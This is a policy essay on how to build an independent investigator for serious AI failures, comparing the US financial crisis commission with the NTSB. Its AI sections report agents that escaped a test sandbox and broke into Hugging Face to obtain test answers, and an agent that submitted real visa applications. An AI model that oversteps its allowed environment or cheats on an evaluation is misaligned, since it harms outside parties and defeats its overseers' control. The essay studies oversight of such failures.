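# Designing an independent investigator for serious AI failures

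## What failure investigations do and what exists for AI

A failure investigation is an inquiry into why an accident or other serious breakdown happened. Plane crashes and bank failures have long prompted such inquiries. Some investigators work mainly to prevent a repeat, others to give the public a trustworthy account of an event that shocked the country. Courts, prosecutors and legislators also establish facts after failures, but usually to reach a verdict or write a new law.

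Artificial intelligence has begun to produce failures that need this kind of investigation. In 2026, AI agents (systems that pursue a task by taking actions on a computer with little supervision) broke out of test environments, entered other organisations' networks and submitted forms to a real government department. So far, the company that built the system has usually investigated the failure. It holds nearly all the evidence, but it also has the most to lose from the findings. A government investigation would also face distrust, because Americans who distrust the administration in power will discount whatever its officials conclude. An investigator of AI failures therefore has to establish why a system failed and give people of opposing politics reason to believe its findings.

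Governments have mostly relied on two kinds of body to investigate failures. One is the *safety board*, a permanent public body of specialists that investigates accidents to prevent repetition and neither regulates nor punishes. The best-known example is the US National Transportation Safety Board. It must issue a statement of *probable cause*, its formal finding on why an accident happened, and it usually adds recommendations, which regulators and manufacturers are free to reject. Because the board is permanent, its staff and methods are in place before an accident occurs. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew a lesson for AI from transport, where boards identify root causes and safety measures can then be based on their findings.

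A *crisis commission* is a temporary body that politicians appoint to explain one major event. Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009, for example. Party leaders typically pick the members in agreed proportions. The commissioners hire a staff, hold hearings, publish a report and disband. The main advantage of a crisis commission is its political balance. Appointees of both parties may not sign the same account, but if they do, neither side can easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda.

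### Causes, contributing factors and convenient stories

Either kind of body has to say what caused an event, which is hard. For example, a tenant in a rented flat puts a pan of oil on the hob and goes to answer the door. The oil overheats and catches fire. Old grease in the extractor hood, which the landlord has not cleaned in years, spreads the flames to the cupboards. The smoke alarm has a dead battery, so the tenant comes back several minutes too late.

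A *cause* is something without which the event would not have happened, such as the unattended oil. A *contributing factor* is a condition that made the failure more likely or worse without being sufficient for it. The grease and the dead battery are contributing factors, since neither could have started a fire. But the classification depends on which event investigators choose to explain. The grease is irrelevant to why the pan caught fire, but it starts to look like a cause of the kitchen burning down, because a pan fire under a clean hood might well have gone out by itself.

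A *single-cause narrative* explains a failure by one decisive factor, usually one that suits the teller. After a kitchen fire, the landlord will blame a careless tenant and the tenant a negligent landlord, and neither is lying. A *multi-causal finding* names the oil, the grease and the dead smoke alarm battery, gives evidence for each (such as burn marks or the date of the last cleaning bill) and explains how they combined. Someone who disagrees can then dispute a particular link, and investigators can propose a repair for each one. Causes can be traced back a long way. The battery was dead because nobody checked the alarms, nobody checked them because the letting agent had no schedule, and the chain continues back to housing law. The *stop rule* is the rule, written or unwritten, by which an investigator decides to trace causes no further, and it has a large effect on who appears responsible.

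AI failures lead to the same competing accounts. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes harm or breaks limits its operator set. The incident at the centre of the present debate took place in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said the agents were its own. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount what was public by then. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. For the test it had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software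 flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

The incident could be blamed on a careless laboratory, a dangerous model, or both, and outsiders in July did not have the facts to decide. Arnold and Llerena list many of these missing facts as open questions, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. They include how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the prompts and incentives pushed the agents towards cheating, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. A flimsy sandbox and a model disposed to cheat could both be causes, as the oil and the grease were. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the administration's embrace of legal liability sets up conflicts over who pays, and a party that may have to pay has a strong motive to blame a single culprit other than itself.

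### What developers have to report

An investigator must first learn of a failure, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have escaped its control. The US reporting duties therefore come from state laws. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours of discovery if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, require reports within 72 hours.

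The three statutes share a definition of an incident, which matters more than their deadlines. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or damage above one billion dollars. Only the fourth can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring it out, and it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". According to Arnold and Llerena, a developer whose incident qualifies has to report little more than the date and a brief summary.

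The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track "serious incidents" and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. OpenAI notified the office about the Hugging Face break-in. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. The Act's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, and the break-in arguably involved none of these. European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

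### The federal definitions and the White House process

In October 2026, three US agencies tried to describe such events more precisely. The federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The Trump administration often calls AI "super intelligence", and the title follows that usage.

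The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator put in place to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys a malicious instruction that an outsider planted in a web page, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. An incident can qualify even if it harms no outsiders. A *near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The agencies also distinguish control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source, and no hacking is required, so an agent that makes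 unauthorised payments would qualify.

Hoefer (2026) gives a good example in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was testing a model by having it fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy would not load, the model searched for the real form, found it on the State Department's public site and submitted that instead. The government received 20 unfinished visa applications this way, in May and in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems, so a law that applies only after injury or large losses would miss the episode. It looks very much like a control incident under the federal definition.

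Hoefer also explains that near misses deserve their own category because a collection of them can show which safeguard repeatedly comes close to failing, while a single accident shows what failed once. For this purpose, the agencies have opened channels for companies to report both accidents and near misses. They also ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse root causes and write after-action reports. All of this is advice, and most of it asks developers to investigate themselves. The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection and information sharing as work still to be done.

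The White House has also started its own reporting process. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared in early October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted this declaration, the task force's first action. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a way for developers to alert the government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. That scope is wider than the three agencies', since it includes cases where an outsider makes the model misbehave. At the same meeting, the task force began a 120-day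 period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The officials discussed no new laws or rules.

As of early December 2026 there is no public sign that Michael has finished. The latest report of progress, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, covers a task force meeting on 12 November where he described continuing work with the companies on standard reporting protocols. It deserves some caution because it appeared on a software vendor's news page and gets the date of the meeting wrong. Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* lists five deadlines that six companies accepted in a set of commitments the White House published on 3 December, and none of the deadlines concerns incident reporting.

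It is also unclear what would happen to a company that kept quiet. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). In October Michael spoke of using export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. By mid-November the emphasis had shifted to leniency. Emergent reports that the task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage reports, and Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, also says it encouraged regulators not to crack down on companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Both approaches can lead companies to report failures, but neither establishes an investigator.

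### The missing investigation

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief for the AI governance think tank GovAI, Zaheed Kara finds that the present regimes do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. The public heard about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the developers' own announcements, not through mandatory reporting.

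In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents escaped a leading developer's sandbox and broke into another company. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's law, which is the country's main law on the subject.

The statute helps explain this result. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the fourth category could apply, and Arnold and Llerena had worked through its conditions in July. The first condition was that the models deceived OpenAI. They got round its restrictions and went after stolen answers, but one could also say that they used every means open to them, and no public evidence showed whether they had tried to hide it. The second was that this happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. Arguably it did, since OpenAI had set out to measure hacking skill on a contained task and had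 not planned an attack on a real company. The third, that the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet, because a break-in with modest losses is far less serious than mass injury. Arnold and Llerena object that the test is backwards, because often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the danger to the public has grown, without the information that a report would supply.

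A lower threshold would make more incidents reportable, but it would not require an independent investigation. If California had ruled that this incident qualified, OpenAI would have sent the state a date and a short description. SB 53 would not have obliged anyone outside the company to read the agents' transcripts (the records of each agent's run), question the engineers or test OpenAI's explanation against a rival one. The EU comes closer to an independent investigation, since a public authority, the AI Office, is now looking into the case. But the AI Office also enforces the Act, and whether OpenAI met its legal duties is a narrower question than why its agents behaved as they did. Kara notes that the EU regime does not require an independent external investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

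The companies have disclosed more than the law required. OpenAI published a technical report on Hugging Face and let the evaluation organisation METR investigate. In September it announced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six further incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications. But disclosure has been uneven. After one of its agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and by Fischer and Presta's account Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. When disclosure is voluntary, the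 company decides when to disclose and how much. Kara finds that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

Kara's main proposal in the brief is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Kara would also extend reporting to near misses and to what models do during training, testing and internal use, and specify which data developers must preserve. Other proposals cover tracing agents to whoever runs them and checking that developers make the repairs they promise.

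Hoefer points out that the more candid a report is about what failed and what the engineers knew, the more useful it is to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company that expects its report to be used in court will write a guarded one. Kara proposes piloting safe harbours to shield companies that report early and frankly, and the liability relief that the White House floated in November rests on similar reasoning. Relying on companies' goodwill may not be enough, however. CSET found that voluntary reporting in health care left incidents unreported and produced data that nobody could properly compare.

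CSET's proposal, which predates the state laws, went further than a duty to report. It recommended an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and issue safety recommendations. The United States has not created such an agency. For now it has the December commitment by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could in principle investigate a particular failure, but the companies have promised only to hire auditors, and each will hire its own.

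## How the US financial crisis inquiry split into three accounts

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had a founding statute, subpoena power and its own staff, all of which an investigator of AI failures still lacks. But its ten members ended with three different explanations of the crisis. House prices in the United States began to fall in 2007, and very many borrowers defaulted. In September 2008, ten large financial firms failed, nearly failed or had to restructure. The panic that followed pushed the economy into a deep slump.

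Congress created the commission in May 2009 through a statute that Keith Hennessey, who became a member, has posted in full. The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader, both Democrats, appointed three members each, and the two Republican minority leaders appointed two each. Sitting legislators and government employees could not serve. Congress wanted prominent people with experience in fields such as banking, economics and housing, but did not require them to be politically neutral. The Democratic leaders chose Phil Angelides, a California politician, as chairman. The Republican leaders chose Bill Thomas, a former chairman of the House committee that writes tax law, as vice chairman.

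Some rules protected the minority. The commission could issue a subpoena only if Angelides and Thomas agreed, or if a majority including at least one Republican appointee voted for it. The two men also had to hire the director and staff together. Congress gave the commission a broad mandate of 22 topics, among them fraud, monetary policy, credit ratings, pay and short-selling, and also asked it to explain why each major firm had collapsed. The commissioners had to refer suspected lawbreakers to the Attorney General and report on 15 December 2010.

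Congress initially gave the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission $8 million. Commissioners of both parties agreed in November 2009 that this would not be enough, according to *An Examination of Attacks Against the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The commission received another $1.8 million at the end of July 2010, less than five months before its deadline. In August and September it was still hiring writers and choosing a senior editor, according to its minutes (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2010).

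Some of the work was bipartisan. The staff was divided by task rather than by party. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) reported 19 days of public hearings and interviews with more than 700 witnesses. In October 2010 Thomas voted with the Democrats to refer possible misconduct at the investment bank Merrill Lynch to the Justice Department. Peter Wallison, a Republican appointee and former Reagan administration lawyer, voted with them to refer possible accounting fraud at Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company.

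### The last two months

The drafts came late. In August the commissioners expected to review text in September, and in October the executive director, Wendy Edelberg, promised several chapters within days. But Wallison (2011) said in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, his testimony to a House committee, that the first drafts reached him in November, in no particular order. On 17 November a majority voted to postpone the report until January. The four Republicans said in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Republican Commissioners respond to changed date for delivery of final report* (2010) that they had voted against the delay, and noted that the commission had already had more than a year.

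On 15 December, the statutory deadline for the commission's report, the four Republican appointees published their own nine-page preliminary findings as the American Action Forum's *Financial Crisis Primer* (2010). Wallison testified that he first received a complete draft of the majority's report that day. The draft was almost 900 double-spaced pages long, and the commission was due to vote on it eight days later.

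The commissioners also fought over vocabulary. The American Prospect (2010), a liberal magazine, relayed a report that all four Republicans had voted in a private meeting to ban the terms "Wall Street", "shadow banking", "interconnection" and "deregulation" from the text. Brooksley Born, one of the six who voted against the ban, confirmed this. Wallison replied in HuffPost that the Republicans had only wanted precision. He complained that the drafts applied "Wall Street" to Countrywide, a mortgage lender based in California, and "shadow banking" to almost any financial firm. He had a point about "shadow banking", which can cover hedge funds, money market funds and Fannie Mae, but removing the term would not have defined it.

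The commissioners also quarrelled over how to publish the dissents. Thomas (2011), in *Statement of Bill Thomas*, told the same House committee about two 6–4 votes on 6 December. The majority decided that dissents would appear "along with" the report instead of "in" it, and that each commissioner's dissent could fill no more than nine pages of the commercial edition. It set no limit for its own text of more than 500 pages. At a meeting in January, Thomas pointed out that the report had grown by another 50 pages and asked whether the dissenters might have ten pages each. Angelides said the number was set, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's (2011) notes. The full dissents still went to Congress and onto the commission's website.

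The commissioners adopted the report on 23 December 2010, in a meeting that lasted about an hour. The six Democratic appointees voted for it and the four Republican appointees voted against it. Dissenters had until 5 p.m. the next day, Christmas Eve, to file. The commission published the report and the dissents on 27 January 2011.

### Three explanations

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission held that the crisis was avoidable. The commission's summary lists widespread failures of financial regulation, dramatic breakdowns in corporate governance, excessive borrowing by households and banks, unprepared policymakers and breaches of ethics at all levels. The majority said the collapse of a housing bubble triggered the crisis, after low interest rates, easy credit, scant regulation and toxic mortgages had inflated it. They put most weight on people who could have acted and did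 not, and argued that the government had ample power to prevent the crisis but chose not to use it. Insurance Journal (2011) described the report as a scathing critique of the deregulation that Alan Greenspan had championed as head of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

Three of the Republicans disagreed in a joint dissent. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, named ten essential causes, which form a rough sequence:

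1. Savings from China, other developing countries and oil exporters flowed into the United States and Europe, and investors accepted less reward for risk, which produced a credit bubble.
2. A housing bubble grew alongside it.
3. Lenders issued vast numbers of high-risk mortgages.
4. Banks packaged these loans into securities, and rating agencies wrongly graded them as safe.
5. Financial firms concentrated their bets on housing.
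6. The same firms held too little capital and relied on loans that they had to renew daily.
7. Some firms were so entangled with others that policymakers feared to let them fail.
8. Unconnected firms failed together because they had made the same bet.
9. The failures of September 2008 set off a panic.
10. The panic caused a severe contraction in the wider economy.

Thomas testified that each cause was necessary and that together they were sufficient. The dissenters did not really show that their list meets this demanding standard. Several items are more stages of the crisis than separate causes, and the dissenters themselves wrote that the causes of the housing bubble were "still poorly understood". But they did separate large causes from small ones. They classed mortgage fraud as a contributing factor because lenders could make enough bad loans without breaking the law. They thought US interest-rate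 policy might have amplified the credit bubble but had not caused it.

Their best evidence was that Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland had housing bubbles too, though some of them had mortgage systems very unlike the American one. Large banks also failed in several European countries, often under stricter rules. Explanations that depend on Washington's regulators or American housing policy do not easily account for those cases.

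Wallison dissented alone, arguing that the crisis would not have happened without government housing policy. In 1992 Congress set goals for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, to support more loans to people on modest incomes. The housing department tightened these goals under Presidents Clinton and Bush and pressed other lenders to make more such loans. In Wallison's account, there were not enough borrowers with good credit to meet the targets, so lenders lowered their standards. By his figures, 27 million American mortgages, about half of the total, were risky by 2008. When house prices stopped rising, borrowers defaulted on these loans and investors fled mortgage securities, which forced banks to write down their assets. The government's rescue of the bank Bear Stearns then led investors to expect more rescues, and its refusal to rescue Lehman Brothers caused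 the panic.

Wallison objected to his colleagues' stop rule, complaining that they never asked why lenders had made so many bad mortgages. He argued that the United States had seen low interest rates, foreign money and overconfidence about house prices before without a mortgage crisis on this scale, and that the difference this time was the number of weak loans.

Wallison's challenge to the majority and the joint dissenters was fair, but he drew too much from it. He allowed that other factors played "some role" once the defaults began, yet he concluded that if housing policy was responsible, failures of regulation and risk management were not. That conclusion does not follow, because a crisis can have more than one necessary cause. Even if the crisis would not have happened without the housing goals, it might also not have happened if banks had held more capital or the rating agencies had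 done their work.

The R Street Institute (2018), a free-market think tank, later observed that the commission's report was really three reports. These did not divide into one cause for each party. Only Wallison gave something close to a single-cause explanation. The joint dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, dismissed such explanations as incomplete, and in a newspaper article they attributed the housing-policy story to a fellow commissioner. They also rejected claims that either too little or too much regulation had caused the crisis. They criticized the majority's account as so broad that it was a list of bad events, writing, "When everything is important, nothing is." But PBS found that the majority and the joint dissenters agreed that many mortgage lenders had behaved badly and that the process of turning mortgages into securities had gone wrong.

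### Counting the risky mortgages

Wallison's figure of 27 million risky loans is the easiest claim in the dispute to check. It came from Edward Pinto, a former chief credit officer of Fannie Mae and a colleague of Wallison's at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In March 2010 Pinto gave the commission a 70-page memorandum in which he put the number at more than 25 million. He later raised it to about 27 million, out of some 55 million mortgages in the country.

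The total depends heavily on what counts as risky. Analysts usually mean subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit, and "Alt-A" loans, which have some other weakness such as missing proof of income. Pinto (2010), in *High LTV, Subprime, and Alt-A Originations 1992-2007*, also used categories for loans above 90% of a home's value and for loans that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured. These additions had some basis, since about 83% of the FHA's loans from 2002 to 2007 exceeded the 90% mark, and the agency expected to pay claims on 21% of its 2006 loans and 24% of its 2007 loans.

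David Min quotes Wallison's breakdown of the loans in a critique for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. By Wallison's count, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bore the risk on 12 million of them, and the FHA and other agencies on 5 million. Another 2.2 million came from a housing department programme and from banks under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages them to lend in poorer neighbourhoods. Wallison therefore blamed the government for more than 19 million loans, which leaves fewer than 8 million for everybody else.

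The commission's staff tested this count. One staff member spent more than 20 hours on Pinto's documents and found arithmetic errors, but thought the faulty premises mattered more. Pinto had put very different loans under one label. The staff used Federal Reserve figures to separate them and compare how each kind had performed. In the final report, the majority found that loans under the Community Reinvestment Act in poorer areas were half as likely to default as similar loans from independent mortgage companies.

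Min's own figures support the same conclusion. In a Center for American Progress report, he wrote that the federal government, including Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, owned or guaranteed 67% of all mortgages but only 32% of the seriously delinquent ones. Private-label securities, the bundles of mortgages that banks sold without government backing, accounted for 13% of loans and 42% of serious delinquencies. A private-label loan was therefore nearly seven times as likely to be seriously delinquent as a government-backed one. A count that gives both kinds of loan equal weight will badly overstate the government's part in the losses.

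Default rates are an incomplete measure of risk, because a loan can be risky when it is made and still be repaid. So the staff began collecting data on individual loans to measure how risky they had looked beforehand. They consulted mortgage economists and started to build special computing resources, then abandoned the project as infeasible. They decided that their earlier analyses were enough to judge Pinto's main claim. Those analyses probably were enough, but the commission never produced a count of risky loans to rival Pinto's, based on risk at the time of lending.

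Even a perfect count of the risky loans would not explain why they existed. Min argued in a Center for American Progress paper that Alt-A loans made up 65% of the "high risk" mortgages that Pinto attributed to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that these loans would not have qualified for the government's housing goals. If so, the two companies took on most of their risky loans for some other reason, such as profit, and an important step in Wallison's causal argument fails.

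Federal Reserve economists Avery and Brevoort (2011) tested that link directly in *The subprime crisis*. They compared neighbourhoods just inside the policies' eligibility threshold, which count towards a lender's obligations, with very similar ones just outside, which do not. If the policies caused bad lending, loans just inside the threshold should have done worse, but they did not. The economists also checked whether areas with more lending by banks subject to the Community Reinvestment Act, or more loan sales to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had worse results. Areas where those banks did more of the lending had fewer delinquencies and less risky loans. The journal version, *The Subprime Crisis* (Avery and Brevoort, 2015), keeps both approaches. The New Republic's *Did The Federal Government Cause The Subprime Meltdown?* describes another study, which found no evidence that the policies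 had increased lending to the targeted groups, made it cheaper or loosened its standards.

Wallison could still reply that, as he believed, competition for borrowers had lowered standards across the whole market. If so, neighbourhoods on both sides of a threshold would have suffered equally, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. The tests are therefore much stronger evidence against a direct effect of the policies than against a national one. But a national effect should have left other traces, and the evidence from private-label loans and foreign housing bubbles makes it hard to believe that housing policy was the main cause, although no data can show what would have happened in 2008 without the housing goals.

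### The House investigations

Politicians had begun blaming housing policy for the crisis before the commission started work. On 1 July 2009, the month the commissioners were appointed, the Republican staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform issued *The Role of Government Affordable Housing Policy in Creating the Global Financial Crisis* (2009), which traced the crisis to federal intervention in the housing market.

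Darrell Issa, the committee's senior Republican, announced an investigation of the commission in July 2010, alleging financial mismanagement, conflicts of interest and a partisan staff. His party won the House that November and he became chairman. He renewed his demand for documents two days before the commission published its report. He scheduled a hearing for 13 July 2011, then postponed it indefinitely. On 13 July, the Democratic staff published *An Examination of Attacks*, which drew on more than 400,000 internal documents.

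The documents are good evidence against some of Issa's charges. Thomas had led the request for more money, months before Issa complained about it, and Thomas and Angelides had hired the staff together. The documents also contradict Wallison's testimony that the other commissioners never received Pinto's research. Wallison had e-mailed it to all of them himself, and the staff had interviewed Pinto. In August 2010 Wallison sent Pinto a confidential staff memo about the mortgage data. The commission's lawyer judged that sending it breached the commission's ethics rules and its agreement with the Federal Reserve.

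The Democrats' report was partisan too. They chose which e-mails to quote and examined Republicans much more closely than their own party. *How the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Suppressed Dissent*, from Institutional Economics, reproduces a reply in which Wallison said Angelides had intended from the outset to blame private greed and weak regulation. The documents are good evidence of who sent what to whom, but they cannot establish what Angelides intended.

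### Why the commissioners did not agree

Thomas blamed the appointments for the split. Democrats had six seats, six votes were enough to send a report to Congress, and "the math was simple". The commission's record partly supports him. The parties worked together on hiring staff and issuing subpoenas, where the majority needed some Republican cooperation, but the majority could adopt the report without any. Thomas also said, however, that the differences of opinion were not large enough to rule out a bipartisan report. The majority and the joint dissenters agreed on a good deal, and nine of the ten commissioners rejected Wallison's theory, so a report with nine signatures and one dissent may have been possible.

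The timetable made that much harder. Thomas testified that the commission had enough money, time and staff. That may be true overall, but the commission spent too little of its time negotiating over text. According to Thomas, the majority first showed the Republicans its final findings and conclusions four days before the vote. Commissioners were also still changing their views. In *The three man FCIC dissent (Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin, Thomas)*, Hennessey called the paper he had signed with Wallison in December a "temporary placeholder" and said the January dissent made a fundamentally different argument. If the commissioners had had a full draft in September, they might have learned earlier that Wallison was the outlier.

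Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main reform of financial regulation after the crisis, in July 2010, five months before the inquiry's report was due. From then on, a finding that weak regulation had caused the crisis would help Democrats defend the law they had passed and make it harder for Republicans to repeal it. The day after the Republicans won the House, Wallison e-mailed Douglas Holtz-Eakin that their separate statements should "not undermine the ability of the new House GOP" to change or repeal the Act. Wallison later testified that if housing policy caused the crisis, the new restrictions on banks were unnecessary. The e-mail does not prove that he chose his theory for its political use, and Holtz-Eakin went on to sign a dissent that rejected that theory.

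Some of the disagreement was substantive and would have remained under better rules. The economist John Taylor argued that the Federal Reserve had inflated the housing bubble by keeping interest rates too low. Greenspan and his successor Ben Bernanke disputed this, and the joint dissenters called the debate "complex and thus far unresolved". A commission could not have settled it by questioning witnesses, but it could have set out the evidence on each side and said what remained unknown. The joint dissenters complained that the staff had spent thousands of hours investigating firms and far too few on economic analysis. Wallison noted that the original list of hearings included one on macroeconomic factors, which the commission never held.

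## The case for a permanent technical safety board

Fielding, Lo and Yang (2010) suggested that finance should copy the way the United States investigates plane crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates these crashes, has a permanent staff of about 400 full-time employees, who follow much the same procedure for a derailed train as for a crashed airliner.

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 and separated it fully from the Department of Transportation through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. According to the NTSB, the Act requires it to investigate accidents and to evaluate how well other government agencies protect safety. The President nominates and the Senate confirms its five members, who vote on its reports.

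### How the board investigates an accident

Some of the board's specialists are always on call, and after a major crash they leave for the site within hours. An investigator-in-charge runs the work and divides it among groups, each covering a subject such as engines, air traffic control or crew performance. One of the board's five members usually travels with them to brief the press, and tries to give out facts without guessing at the cause.

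The aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and the relevant records until the board takes charge of them. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, unless the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, decides that the crash may have been a deliberate crime.

The board then brings in organisations with relevant technical knowledge, under an arrangement called the *party system*. The parties to an airline crash investigation typically include the airline, the companies that built the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, always takes part. The parties' experts join the groups and work under an NTSB employee. The parties may not send lawyers or insurers.

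The party system exists mainly because 400 people cannot know every aircraft as well as its builders do. The parties also watch one another. A manufacturer that wants to blame the pilots has to make its case in front of the pilots' union. Fielding and colleagues say this openness to all interested parties enables the board to produce "definitive analyses of even the most complex accidents".

Each group writes a factual report, which the parties check for errors. The board later publishes these reports in a docket with interview transcripts and data, but no analysis. It sometimes also questions witnesses at a public hearing. People who later disagree about the cause therefore start from the same published record. The commissioners in the financial inquiry, by contrast, argued about facts, causes and vocabulary at once, mostly in their last two months.

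The parties do not take part in the analysis. They can send the board their own view of what caused the accident, which also goes into the docket, but only the staff draft the report. The five members then discuss the draft with the staff in a public meeting, amend it and vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. Members who disagree can file separate statements. Critics object that a formal statement of probable cause encourages a search for one culprit, although the board can name several causes and often does.

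Congress does not let anyone suing for damages use the board's report as evidence. The parties therefore have less reason to fight over its wording, but they still have some, because lawyers can use the investigators' factual reports and read the board's published conclusions.

The board addresses each recommendation to an agency, company or other organisation. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those that concern the department, but does not have to accept them. The board's staff grade the replies and keep pressing the recipients to act. A reply counts as unacceptable if the agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long to act (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*).

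### Why the board has no power over the rules

The NTSB cannot write safety rules or fine anyone for breaking them, which its supporters regard as a strength. A regulator that investigates a crash may have to decide whether its own rules were too weak or its own inspectors too lax, and it has an interest in the answer. Fuller writes in *New Investigatory Power for the NTSB* that if the FAA guards air transport, the board's reports "help to guard the guardians".

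The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61* draws a similar contrast between the NTSB and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Both are independent federal agencies, but it describes the NTSB's conclusions about causes and remedies as generally "unassailable" and the nuclear regulator's as much less so. The organisation has criticised the nuclear regulator for decades and is not a neutral judge, but its complaint illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a regulator that clears itself deserved to be cleared.

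The separation also gives witnesses less to fear, because the investigator cannot revoke a licence, although the FAA's presence as a party to the investigation weakens this protection. The board can also recommend whatever it thinks would prevent the next accident. Regulators have to consider what a measure would cost, which is partly why they turn down some of the board's recommendations.

In Europe, the AI Office is in the same position as the FAA. It enforces the AI Act, so to give an honest account of the Hugging Face break-in, it might have to say that the Act, or its own supervision of OpenAI, was inadequate. The office may be willing to say so, but a separate board could do it without criticising itself.

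### Whether the board has saved lives

Fielding and colleagues argue that the board's recommendations, where regulators and industry adopted them, have been "remarkably effective" in reducing transport deaths since 1967. They think other industries, including finance, could manage systemic risk better by studying how the board is organised. In *A Case Study of Planned Adaptation in Aviation*, Vascik, Oye and McCray (2014) similarly argue that the board helped reduce airline accidents and deaths by setting up a rigorous process for constantly evaluating and updating safety standards.

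Transport deaths have fallen a great deal since 1967, but many other things changed over the same period. In the clearest example, US road deaths fell from more than five per 100 million miles driven in 1967 to close to one in 2010. The NTSB investigates only a handful of the millions of road crashes each year, so seat belts, sturdier cars and laws against drunk driving must account for far more of the improvement than its investigations do, even though the board campaigned for some of those measures.

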